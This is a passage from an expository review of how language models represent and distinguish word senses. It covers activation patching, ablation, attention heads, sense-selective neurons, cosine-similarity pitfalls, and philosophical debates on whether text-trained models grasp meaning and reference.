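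Newer models have probably improved on this. Misleading sentences often involve an uncommon sense, as they did in the translation tests, and GPT-5.5 handles most uncommon senses correctly in ordinary text, so it is probably harder to mislead than the translation systems of 2020. But in ordinary text, the topic seldom suggests the wrong sense. Measuring how often the models of late 2026 follow a misleading cue would require matched sentences like those in *Fool Me If You Can*, with people answering the same questions.

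## Interventions inside the model

If a classifier can use a word's vectors to tell its senses apart, the vectors contain information that differs between the senses, but the model may not use that information. A word's vector also contains traces of its position and of nearby punctuation, and some of these traces may not affect what the model predicts.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes whether a model encodes a property from whether a component causes a behaviour. A trained classifier can answer the first question, but to answer the second, researchers have to change the component while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

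### Swapping vectors and switching off components

Activation patching is the more precise of the two main methods. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the sentences "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre sentence and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.
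3. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

To study word senses, researchers take two sentences that use the same word with different meanings and patch the model's activations from one into the other. The patch doesn't change what the sentences share, so it can only show how the model handles their differences. If the sentences differ in more than the sense of that word, the patch carries those other differences too.

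The layer also matters. A vector from a late layer already includes the results of all earlier processing at that position, so a successful patch there doesn't show where that processing happened.

Ablation means switching a component off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to zeros, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Both kinds of ablation also remove whatever the component does besides the function being studied.

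A small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because another may take over when it fails. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss.

### Closer vectors, different predictions

Scott and colleagues used both methods on three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They tested homonyms such as "bank" and words whose meaning has drifted, such as "mouse", which can mean the animal or the computer device.

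They first measured the distance between a word's two vectors at every layer, using 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms and 86 to 94 with drifted words, depending on the model. They also used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. This gives a predicted next word for each layer. To compare the predictions $P$ and $Q$ from the two sentences, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical:

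$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities that the two predictions give to word $i$.

For homonyms in GPT-2, the average divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. It also peaked late in the other two models. The distance between the vectors followed a different course, rising until the middle layers and then falling. (In Qwen it rose again in the very last layer.)

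Some of the increase in divergence may have little to do with ambiguity. Predictions tend to be vague in early layers and confident in late ones, and two confident predictions of different words diverge widely. An unambiguous word in two different contexts might show a similar increase, but the researchers didn't test this.

The patching experiment required sentences of matching structure with the target word at the same position, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 drifted pairs per model. The researchers swapped the target word's vector between the two sentences, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most probable next words then matched the top ten for the sentence the vector came from. The table shows the results for homonyms, with the overlap averaged over both directions of the swap. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

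| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama, distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, overlap after swap | 34% | 78% | 97% |
| Llama, overlap after swap | 31% | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen, overlap after swap | 24% | 68% | 95% |

Drifted words gave nearly the same results, with overlaps of 93 to 97 percent in the late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late vectors still determine the model's output even though they have moved closer together. They suggest this could explain why the similarity ratings from the models Capone and colleagues tested didn't match the models' vectors.

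A transformer predicts the next word only from the final vector at the current position, so swapping that vector in the last layer must swap the prediction completely. An overlap near 95 percent just before that point is therefore close to what the design guarantees, which makes the late-layer figures less impressive than they sound. They do show that two vectors a modest distance apart can lead to very different predictions, which is a good reason not to judge a model's distinctions by cosine alone.

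Swaps in the middle layers are more informative because the model still has many layers to run and can attend to the earlier words of the sentence that received the vector. Those words could shift the prediction back toward the original, yet between two thirds and four fifths of the top predictions followed the swapped vector. By the middle layers, the models therefore seem to rely mainly on the information from the context already in the word's own vector.

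The early swaps may have had almost no effect. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose top ten predictions overlapped by less than 40 percent before the swap, so an overlap of 24 to 34 percent afterwards could be the words that the two lists already shared.

A second measure supports this reading. It divides the swapped prediction's divergence from the original prediction by the swapped prediction's divergence from the other sentence's prediction. A value above 1 means that the swapped prediction is closer to the other sentence's prediction than to the original. In GPT-2, the median for homonyms was at most 0.14 for early swaps and between 22 and 25 for middle swaps.

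In Llama's late layers too, position is unlikely to explain the distances, because the median was 0.19 for reordered words in the word-order control and 0.48 for homonyms. But the control covered only one model and didn't include its predictions, so it doesn't help to interpret the swaps.

In a third experiment, the researchers set a whole layer's vectors to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts survived in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the difference, while zeroing a late one removed roughly a tenth or less by most measures. In Llama, the distance between the vectors never fell by much more than 14 percent, but the difference in predictions fell by 95 to 100 percent whichever layer was zeroed. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama behaved differently. Zeroing a layer destroys far more than information about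 senses, so this experiment is better evidence of how fragile each model is than of where it distinguishes the senses.

### What a swap carries over

Scott and colleagues illustrate their matched sentences with "bank for money" and "bank for fishing", where a swap would change nothing because the cue comes after "bank". In the pair they list for the experiment, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", the cue comes before "bank".

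Even with this better pair, it is unclear what information a swap transfers. By the middle layers, the vector for "bank" in the first sentence contains some information from "steep". After the swap, the overlap would rise if the model's predictions changed because the new vector represents a riverside, but it would also rise if they changed because the vector carries information from "steep", whether or not it represents a riverside.

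Many of the pairs also change the word's part of speech, such as "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight". Nouns and verbs lead to different next words whatever they mean, so a vector that recorded only the part of speech would still transfer much of the prediction. The researchers also selected pairs whose predictions already differed strongly, which excluded cases where a change of sense makes little difference to the next word.

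Two further swaps would help test whether the original result depends on word senses. One would be between two contexts for the same sense, such as "the steep bank" and "the grassy bank". If these swaps carried over the predictions just as well, the original result would have little to do with senses. The other would use an unambiguous word in the original contexts, such as "the steep path" and "the local path".

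In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) make a much smaller change. They start with SmolLM2-360M, a small English model, and train an extra part that gives each word several additional vectors, which supplement the model's ordinary processing. For "article", one of the vectors lies near "published" and another near "newspaper". The researchers can then strengthen one vector by 20 percent and leave everything else unchanged.

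They tested this on 5,161 cases in which people had suggested substitutes for a word in a sentence. They prompted the model for a suitable substitute and measured the total probability it gave to the words people had suggested. When the program picked the vector that most favoured the model's own top predictions, without access to the human answers, this probability rose in 89.8 percent of cases, compared with 50.6 percent for a randomly picked vector.

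The rise averaged only about a tenth of one percent of the original probability. The vector was also picked because it supports the model's top predictions, which makes success likely whenever those predictions resemble the human answers. The extra vectors were added to the model, so the experiment shows that such components can steer its predictions, but not that the original model handles senses this way.

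### Attention to the disambiguating word

If a word's vector reflects its context, some part of the model must add information from that context. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for that part among the attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer and carry out its attention operations. They studied Pythia, a family of left-to-right models whose developers also published versions saved during training. They worked mostly on the models with 14 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training sets.

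Trott and Bergen's noun sentences include pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", which people rated for relatedness. Cosine distances from the 14-million-parameter model accounted for 15 percent of the variation in these ratings. The figure was 52 percent for the 410-million-parameter model and 60 percent for the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The figure for people was 64 percent.

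In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 attended increasingly from "lamb" to "marinated" around the point in training when the distances began to match people's ratings. By the end of training, one of them, head 2, gave the cue an average weight of 0.76 out of 1.

The two heads could be attending to a disambiguating word or just to whatever word comes before. To test this, Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 then attended mainly to "of", while head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Neither head attended to the cue when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", or a noun, as in "The pond was drained". Other heads did, and those for verbs were almost entirely different from those for nouns.

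So the smallest model seems to have a collection of narrow mechanisms. The larger model had several heads that attended to the cue in all these arrangements, though somewhat more strongly for one part of speech.

To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers set the weights that produce their queries and keys to zero. Every word then gets the same score, so a disabled head spreads its attention evenly over the words available to it. In the smallest model, disabling the heads that attend to the cue clearly hurt performance. Over the course of training, the model kept about 21 percentage points less of its performance than when the researchers disabled other heads in the same layer. The gap was about 33 points when they instead reset the weights to their values from the start of training.

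In the 410-million-parameter model, the damage was roughly 30 times smaller, and the layer that best matched people's ratings showed no reliable effect. This model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the small model, so other heads may have much the same function as the chosen ones. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that the chosen heads are unimportant.

This experiment and the swaps by Scott and colleagues test different steps. Rivière and Trott changed the attention and measured the resulting vectors, so their results show how context gets into a vector but not whether the model then uses that vector to predict anything. They also don't know whether the heads respond to ambiguity. They point out that the same heads might attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork", where there is nothing to disambiguate. In that case, the heads' function would be to combine nouns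 with their modifiers, and telling senses apart would be a by-product.

The layer where such heads appear also depends on chance. The researchers examined nine more copies of the smallest model, each trained from different random starting values. All improved at about the same stage, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the others.

### Neurons that respond to a form or a sense

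The small network that follows attention in each layer has a few thousand units called neurons, each of which produces one number. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron that responds to both kinds of bank might be responding to the word "bank" itself rather than to two separate concepts.

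They compared neuron activity for 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor in nine models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The pairs of occurrences had the same word or different words, and the same sense or different senses. If $S$ is the average similarity of the activity for one kind of pair, the contribution of the word form is

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{same word, different sense}}-S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{S_{\text{both the same}}-S_{\text{both different}}}$$

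A positive $R$ means that sharing a form makes neuron activity more alike than sharing a meaning does. $R$ was positive at every layer of every model, but it fell with depth. In GPT-2 it dropped from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in BERT from 0.66 to 0.21.

This fits how the models work, since two occurrences of "bank" start from the same static vector and only gradually come to reflect their contexts. Garcia's tests also showed that unrelated uses of the same form can be too close together. But the comparison somewhat understates the role of meaning, because WordNet's synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, and only 251 of the words had a usable one.

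Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that distinguish senses. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activity for two senses of a word differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if it was active for both senses and the difference was less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons in the 12-layer models were sense-selective for a given word.

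Some of these neurons may have passed the threshold by chance. The words had between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. If activity followed a normal distribution, roughly one neuron in a hundred would pass by chance with five sentences, and only a few in ten thousand would with ten, the average number.

Ablation is a better test. For 53 words, the researchers replaced the activity of 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time with its average. The table shows how this changed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, for sentences using each of a word's two senses. A positive number means worse predictions.

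| Neurons ablated | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing neurons selective for sense B did much more damage to sentences with that sense. The result for sense A is less convincing, because removing random neurons changed perplexity by about as much, in the opposite direction. In a separate test, GPT-2 favoured words that fitted the correct sense, such as "loan" for a financial bank, 73 percent of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than one point.

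GPT-2 therefore uses a small group of neurons whose activity differs between senses, but these neurons may respond to the context rather than the sense. In SemCor, the financial uses of "bank" appear near other financial words, so a neuron that responds to financial contexts would also look sense-selective, and removing it would have the same effect. A researcher could test this by checking whether the same neurons are active for other words in the same contexts.

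Ait Hou and Hwa also examined sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into many features, much as Arora and colleagues broke static vectors down into atoms. Between 18 and 36 percent of the features active for an ambiguous word didn't distinguish its senses, and using four times as many features made little difference.

They interpret such features as responses to word form, but one of their examples was active for 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and on almost half of all inputs. It therefore can't identify any particular form. A feature that fails to distinguish senses doesn't necessarily respond to the word's form.

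### How cosine similarity misleads

Many of the comparisons between vectors rely on cosine similarity, which can be misleading in contextualised models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply, and in the last layer the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction.

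A cosine therefore has to be judged against the average for its layer. Suppose a word's occurrences have an average cosine of 0.95 in a layer where two random words average 0.99. The occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are, even though 0.95 on its own would suggest that context hardly affects them. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average for random words from the word's own average. After this correction, occurrences of the same word became less alike in higher layers in all three models.

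But more variation doesn't mean more senses. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have few meanings in the usual sense but appear in every kind of sentence.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high cosines to a few dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions accounted for 88 percent of the average cosine between random words. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for 97 percent. In word2vec, no dimension contributed more than about 3 percent.

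One large dimension can make different vectors look alike and similar vectors look different when they are compared by cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, though they share only the first number. The cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) is −0.98, even though the only difference is the sign of the first number.

In real models, these dimensions react strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, which have little to do with word senses. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in the old ones, so the pairs of words that counted as similar had almost completely changed.

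A model may hardly use the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and of XLNet, another transformer, though the gap between their influence on cosine and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. Cosine can therefore depend mostly on dimensions that have little effect on the output and hardly reflect differences that do affect it.

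A large dimension that varies with position can hide a division by sense in the other 767 dimensions. It can also produce clean clusters that reflect position, and these will match the senses if one sense happens to occur more often at the start of a sentence. Switching from cosine to k-means removes the effect of a dimension that has the same value for every occurrence, but one that varies a lot still dominates the result because k-means uses squared distances. Garcia's vectors came from the last four layers of BERT, which include layer 11, so some of the errors in those tests may come from the effect of such a dimension on the cosine rather than from the rest of the vector.

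Subtracting the average for random words, as Ethayarajh did, doesn't change which of two pairs is closer. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend rescaling each dimension instead. For a value $x$ in a dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a large sample of text, the new value is

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Rescaling the vectors gives every dimension the same average and the same spread. This brought the cosines closer to people's similarity ratings in nearly all layers of the four models tested. With the original vectors, the last layers often appeared to have lost information about meaning, but after rescaling they matched the ratings about as well as, or better than, the middle layers.

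The same problem affects the finding that a word's two vectors draw closer in late layers, because Scott and colleagues used uncorrected cosines. They argue that a correction would, if anything, strengthen their result, because there is evidence that vectors in left-to-right models crowd together most in the middle layers. GPT-2, one of their three models, doesn't fit this pattern. Going by Timkey and van Schijndel's figures, the average distance between random words is 0.36 in its eleventh layer and 0.12 in its twelfth, while Ethayarajh's estimate for the middle layers is roughly 0.4. The fall in distance from 0.22 to 0.17 for homonyms could therefore come from all of GPT-2's vectors crowding together, without the two senses getting any closer relative to other words.

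The finding looks safer for Llama and Qwen. In a 2025 study that Scott and colleagues cite, Ma and colleagues corrected for crowding and still found that homonyms' senses moved apart and then partly back together in both families of models, though the best layer for separating senses differed between the families. Because the best layer is uncertain, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* reports the separation at every layer, which makes a peak in the middle visible. A researcher who tests only the last layer, with uncorrected cosines, could easily conclude that a model has lost a distinction that its predictions still depend on.

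## Does telling senses apart amount to knowing what a word means?

It seems natural to say that a model which tells the two kinds of "bank" apart knows what "bank" means. That conclusion takes several steps:

1. The model divides the uses of a word by sense.
2. A correct division shows which meaning each group of uses has.
3. The division depends on what the word means in each sentence and not on surface cues.
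4. A model that divides uses by meaning represents those meanings in some detail.
5. Representing meanings in this way is knowing what the word means.

There is plenty of evidence that models separate a word's uses by sense, at least for homonyms, where Kilgarriff's doubts about word senses have little force. The other steps in the argument have less support.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose a program sorts ten sentences containing "bank" into two clusters, with the five river sentences in cluster 1 and the five money sentences in cluster 2. Its adjusted Rand index is 1. If someone swaps the names of the clusters, the same pairs of sentences still share a cluster, so the index is still 1. This is true of any score that depends only on which occurrences are together, including B-cubed. For a clustering $c$, the correct senses $s$ and any renaming $\pi$ of the clusters,

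$$\text{score}(\pi(c),s)=\text{score}(c,s)$$

A perfect score therefore shows that the program divided the uses correctly, but not that it has any information about what either group means. Someone who knows no Hungarian could sort Hungarian sentences by looking for repeated words, and might get them all right. In the test by Eyal and colleagues, people rather than the program named the clusters.

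Swapping the two senses does matter when a program matches occurrences of a word to dictionary definitions. If it gave the financial definition to every river sentence and the river definition to every money sentence, its accuracy would be 0 instead of 100 percent. But a definition is only more text, and Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, repeat the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. A program can link "bank" to "sloping land", and "sloping land" to "hillside", without linking any of them to an actual slope.

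The swapping argument is about scores, but the vectors contain more than the scores measure. In the small test by Lake and Murphy, the vector for "bank" was close to "shore" in a sentence about swimming and closer to "ATM" in one about a deposit. Swapping the two groups would put the river uses next to "ATM", so the neighbouring vectors show which group is which.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that programs can match the word vectors of two languages without any information about which words are translations of each other. For example, if three words in one language lie at distances of 1, 2 and 2.5 from one another, and three words in another language have the same distances, only one way of pairing them preserves the pattern. A program can find that pairing from the distances alone because they are unequal. If they were all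 equal, all six pairings would fit.

Bender and Koller accept that this kind of translation challenges their view that text alone cannot yield meaning. They write that if it became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would seem to contradict them, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A weaker reply is also possible, that matching two patterns requires access to both, and a model trained only on text has the pattern of the words but not the pattern of the things they stand for.

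### What counts as a surface cue

The choice between "semantics" and "surface cues" is less clear than it sounds, because "surface cue" can mean at least three things:

- a nearby word, whatever its relation to the target word
- a feature that has nothing to do with the target word's meaning, such as tense
- any evidence in the text at all

People also rely on surface cues, if any textual evidence counts as one. Bender and Koller borrow the psychologist Herbert Clark's example "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera". Readers use "photographer" and "camera" to work out that a Napoleon is a pose with one hand inside the coat. Nobody would say they failed to understand the word because they needed the rest of the sentence. Using a cue can also require information about meaning. If "airport" moves the vector for "coach" towards vehicles, the model must have information connecting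 airports with vehicles.

A program can go wrong if a nearby word has the same effect whatever its relation to the target. In "The coach missed his bus to the airport", both "bus" and "airport" suggest a vehicle, but the coach is a person. A reader takes account of who missed what, while a program that only added up associations would choose the wrong sense. The experiments with "coach" and with joined sentences suggest that BERT's vectors have this fault to some degree.

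Sensitivity to irrelevant features also counts against a model. BERT's vectors for "indicate" clustered by tense, but no competent reader would take the past tense as a sign that the verb had a different sense. Grammatical features can be relevant, however, like the preposition in "interest on", so one has to judge relevance separately for each word.

An experiment can separate good uses of context from bad ones by keeping the cue word and changing its relation to the target word. A first pair to test could be "The coach missed his bus" and "The coach was faster than the bus". Both contain the cue "bus", but "coach" most likely means a person in the first and a vehicle in the second. Activation patching alone can't separate good uses from bad ones, because a swapped vector brings all of its contextual information with it.

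### From the right sense to a detailed concept

Even if a model uses context as a good reader does, choosing a sense takes little information. Choosing correctly between two equally likely senses takes one bit, and choosing among ten takes about 3.3. Lake and Murphy argue that a full representation of "lead" as a metal would include that it is heavy, flexible and poisonous, and that it blocks radiation. The representation would also leave out whatever belongs only to the word's other senses. A vector can move towards "metal" without containing any of this information.

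Lake and Murphy compare modern vectors with maps that psychologists made in the 1970s from people's ratings of how similar various mammals were. The main dimensions of one map seemed to be size and whether the animal was a predator. The map predicted how quickly people could classify animals, but nobody could have used it to recognise a sheep. Lake and Murphy accept that a vector of several hundred numbers can contain far more information than a two-dimensional map. But they object that closeness between vectors measures similarity, and people use words for much more than judging similarity.

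Lake and Murphy think a theory of word meaning has to account for at least five abilities: describing what one sees, choosing words to suit one's goals, following instructions, understanding new combinations such as "apartment dog", and changing one's beliefs because of what someone says. For example, someone who hears "That knife is dirty" at dinner may fetch a clean one, which requires knowing what knives look like and what they are for. They regard telling senses apart as necessary for a theory of how people represent meaning, but not as enough.

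One reply is that models may have the missing detail, since sense tests don't measure it. GPT-4o's explanations of words in context show that a model can give much more detail than a choice of sense. But those explanations are text, so they are evidence about verbal knowledge of lead, not about the ability to recognise a piece of it. Another reply is that the standard is too high, since many people use the word "lead" correctly without knowing that lead blocks radiation. This is a good objection if the question is whether someone knows the word at all, but Lake and Murphy were asking whether models represent words as people do.

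### What a model stores before it reads the sentence

The initial, static vectors in a transformer could do little more than identify words, while the later layers supply all the information about meaning. Some philosophers and psychologists hold a similar view of people, called meaning eliminativism. They think speakers have no dedicated store of word meanings and work out what a word means in each use from memory and general knowledge.

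*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) tested this idea on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Grindrod and Grindrod used k-means to sort the initial vectors of all 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters, then read through the results. They set aside 74 clusters, most of which contained only symbols and pieces of words, and listed 67 that seemed to group tokens by meaning. These included clusters of body parts, family relations, sports and clothing.

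The list is rather generous, since one of the 67 consists of words like "the" and "and". Spelling also affects the clusters, and capital letters separated words with much the same range of meanings. One cluster of colours and flavours contains "Blue" and "Chocolate", while another contains "purple" and "chocolate".

A second study relied less on judgement. It used published ratings of English words on five measures: valence (how pleasant a word is), concreteness, iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning), taboo, and the age at which people learn the word. For each measure, Grindrod and Grindrod asked whether the words in a cluster could plausibly be a random sample of all the rated words. If the cluster has $m$ rated words, $C_j$ of them in rating band $j$, and a share $p_j$ of all rated words falls in that band, the probability of the cluster's ratings is

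$$P(C\mid p)=\frac{m!}{C_1!\,C_2!\cdots}\prod_j p_j^{\,C_j}$$

The cluster around "horrible" and "disgusting" has 340 words with valence ratings. On a scale whose highest ratings are above 8, 79 percent of these words are rated below 4, compared with 18 percent of all rated words. None of 100,000 random samples of the same size came anywhere near 79 percent.

| Measure | Rated tokens | Clusters that differ from chance |
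|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age of learning | 10,574 | 36 |

Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the taboo clusters and one of the age clusters, which had very few rated words, and they are sceptical about iconicity. They also acknowledge that a cluster may reflect some other property that correlates with the ratings. They consider it implausible that grammar and word endings alone could produce such results, but they dismiss this explanation too quickly for concreteness. A cluster of adverbs ending in "-ly" would contain few concrete words even if the vectors recorded nothing about meaning. Valence is better evidence. "Horrible" and "terrible" are in one cluster and "incredible" and "fantastic" in another, and all four are adjectives, so part of speech can't explain the division.

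RoBERTa's input vectors therefore store information about words as well as identifying them, much as one would expect from word2vec. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models need to store such information in their input vectors, but *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) provides evidence against that. In its experiments, the input vectors came from the visual appearance of characters and stayed fixed throughout training, yet the models still developed representations of meaning in later layers.

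None of this shows that the initial vectors list a word's senses. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) reports that the nearest neighbours of BERT's initial vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". The vector blends the geological and musical senses, as word2vec's would.

Grindrod derives a theory of meaning from the way a transformer turns such blends into contextualised vectors. Philosophers have long disagreed about sentences such as "The Netherlands is flat", which is true if the comparison is with other countries but not if it is with a snooker table. Radical contextualists hold that a word's fixed meaning is never enough to determine what it contributes to a statement. Semantic minimalists hold that words do have fixed meanings that can determine this, even if speakers often convey something else. The transformer fits parts of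 both views, because each word has a fixed vector but attention almost always changes it. It also handles homonyms in the same way as words with related senses, by modifying a single starting vector. Grindrod finds this surprising, since the two meanings of "rock" have no common core to modify.

Using Grindrod's theory to support the claim that models know what words mean would be circular, because Grindrod assumes that models interpret sentences and that the contextualised vectors are the interpretations. Someone who rejects these assumptions can still use the transformer as a scientific model of how interpretation might work, as Grindrod also proposes.

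One of Grindrod's examples shows a difficulty in treating a word's vector as its meaning. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the sentence "London is the capital of England" comes first, although nothing about birds or flying has changed. A defender could reply that the meaning is only one part of the vector, which researchers would have to separate from the rest. Telling senses apart correctly would then be a sign that this part exists, but wouldn't show which part it is.

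### Whether text is enough

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers were split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Bender and Koller argue that it could not. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Training text contains only the expressions, so in their view a model has nothing from which to learn the intents.

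In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, and can only produce the kind of reply that followed similar messages. When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give her a useful answer.

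Bender and Koller's octopus could easily learn that "bat" appears in two kinds of conversation and respond appropriately in each, without being able to identify either kind of bat. So they don't consider sense discrimination evidence that a model has learned meaning, though they allow that BERT has probably learned "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning".

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form, so they exempt those whose training data specifies relations of meaning between pieces of text. BEM arguably falls under this exemption, because it learned from thousands of occurrences that people had matched to the right gloss, but clusters of BERT's unmodified vectors do not. Current chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and many learn from images. They would give the person with the bear sensible advice, whereas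 GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried it. This doesn't refute their argument about systems trained only on form, but most people now use systems that the argument doesn't cover.

Piantadosi and Hill reject the definition itself. Many meaningful words don't refer to any object, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to particular objects, because a stamp could be made of clear glass or exist only online. It is a stamp because people pay for it and use it to have a letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning consists mainly in its relations to other concepts, and reference is an optional part. The octopus then lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut", just as a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O lacks only part of the meaning of "water".

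If they are right, we can't tell from a model's design or training data whether it has meanings. We have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, so studies of word vectors are the right kind of evidence. But the separation of two groups of uses is only one relation. To represent a financial bank, a model should also capture how it relates to loans, deposits and customers, including that the bank lends and the customer repays. Cosine similarity can't show these relations because it is a single number that doesn't distinguish between them. Lake and Murphy report that in LSA, an older kind of static embedding, the nearest neighbours of "dog" include "barked", "leash" and "kennel", whereas fastText gives "puppy", "canine" and "cat". Both lists contain close neighbours, but the LSA words are associated with dogs rather than similar in meaning to "dog".

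The main objection to conceptual role theory is that a network of relations may need some connection to the world to produce meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories which base meaning on inference depend on some interaction with the world, such as pointing and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill accept that perception and action would make a model's meanings richer, but they disagree with the objectors about whether a model without them has any meanings.

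There is now some experimental evidence on how such links form. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children that also describe the scene. They gave "book" one token in the descriptions and an unrelated token in speech, so the models had to learn the connection. They then measured how much a matching description helped a model to predict the spoken word:

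$$G(v)=\text{average of}\;\log\frac{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid c,\,v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid c,\,u_{\text{scene}})}$$

Here $v$ is the tested word, $u$ is a different word and $c$ is the rest of the context. A value above 0 means that "book" in the scene makes "book" in speech more likely than, say, "toy" in the scene does. Across 100 nouns, the models learned such links, and the words' tendency to occur together couldn't fully explain them. The scene descriptions are still text, so Bender and Koller could object that this again links form to form. The objection is weaker against a second experiment, which used pictures instead of descriptions and had similar results.

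The test didn't involve ambiguous words. A version for senses could show a model a picture of the animal or of the sports equipment before the word "bat", and check whether the word's vector shifts toward the matching sense. That would test a link between senses and images, which neither clusters nor glosses can establish.

### Referring without telling apart

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask the narrower question of whether a model's words stand for things in the world. They draw on externalism, a philosophical tradition which holds that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head.

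Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So when Luke uses the name "Peano", it refers to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. It does so because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would not refer to anyone.

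A model's training text has such a history too, whether or not the model has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a model's words refer. They say the crucial question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they leave this open.

On their account, telling senses apart has little to do with reference. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", they say something false about beeches. A model's words might therefore still refer even if its vectors failed to separate two meanings, and perfect separation wouldn't prove that they do. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment also creates a problem for anyone who relies on relations between concepts alone. On this imaginary planet, a different liquid looks and behaves just like water. People there connect the word "water" with all the same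 ideas as people on Earth, but their word refers to the other liquid.

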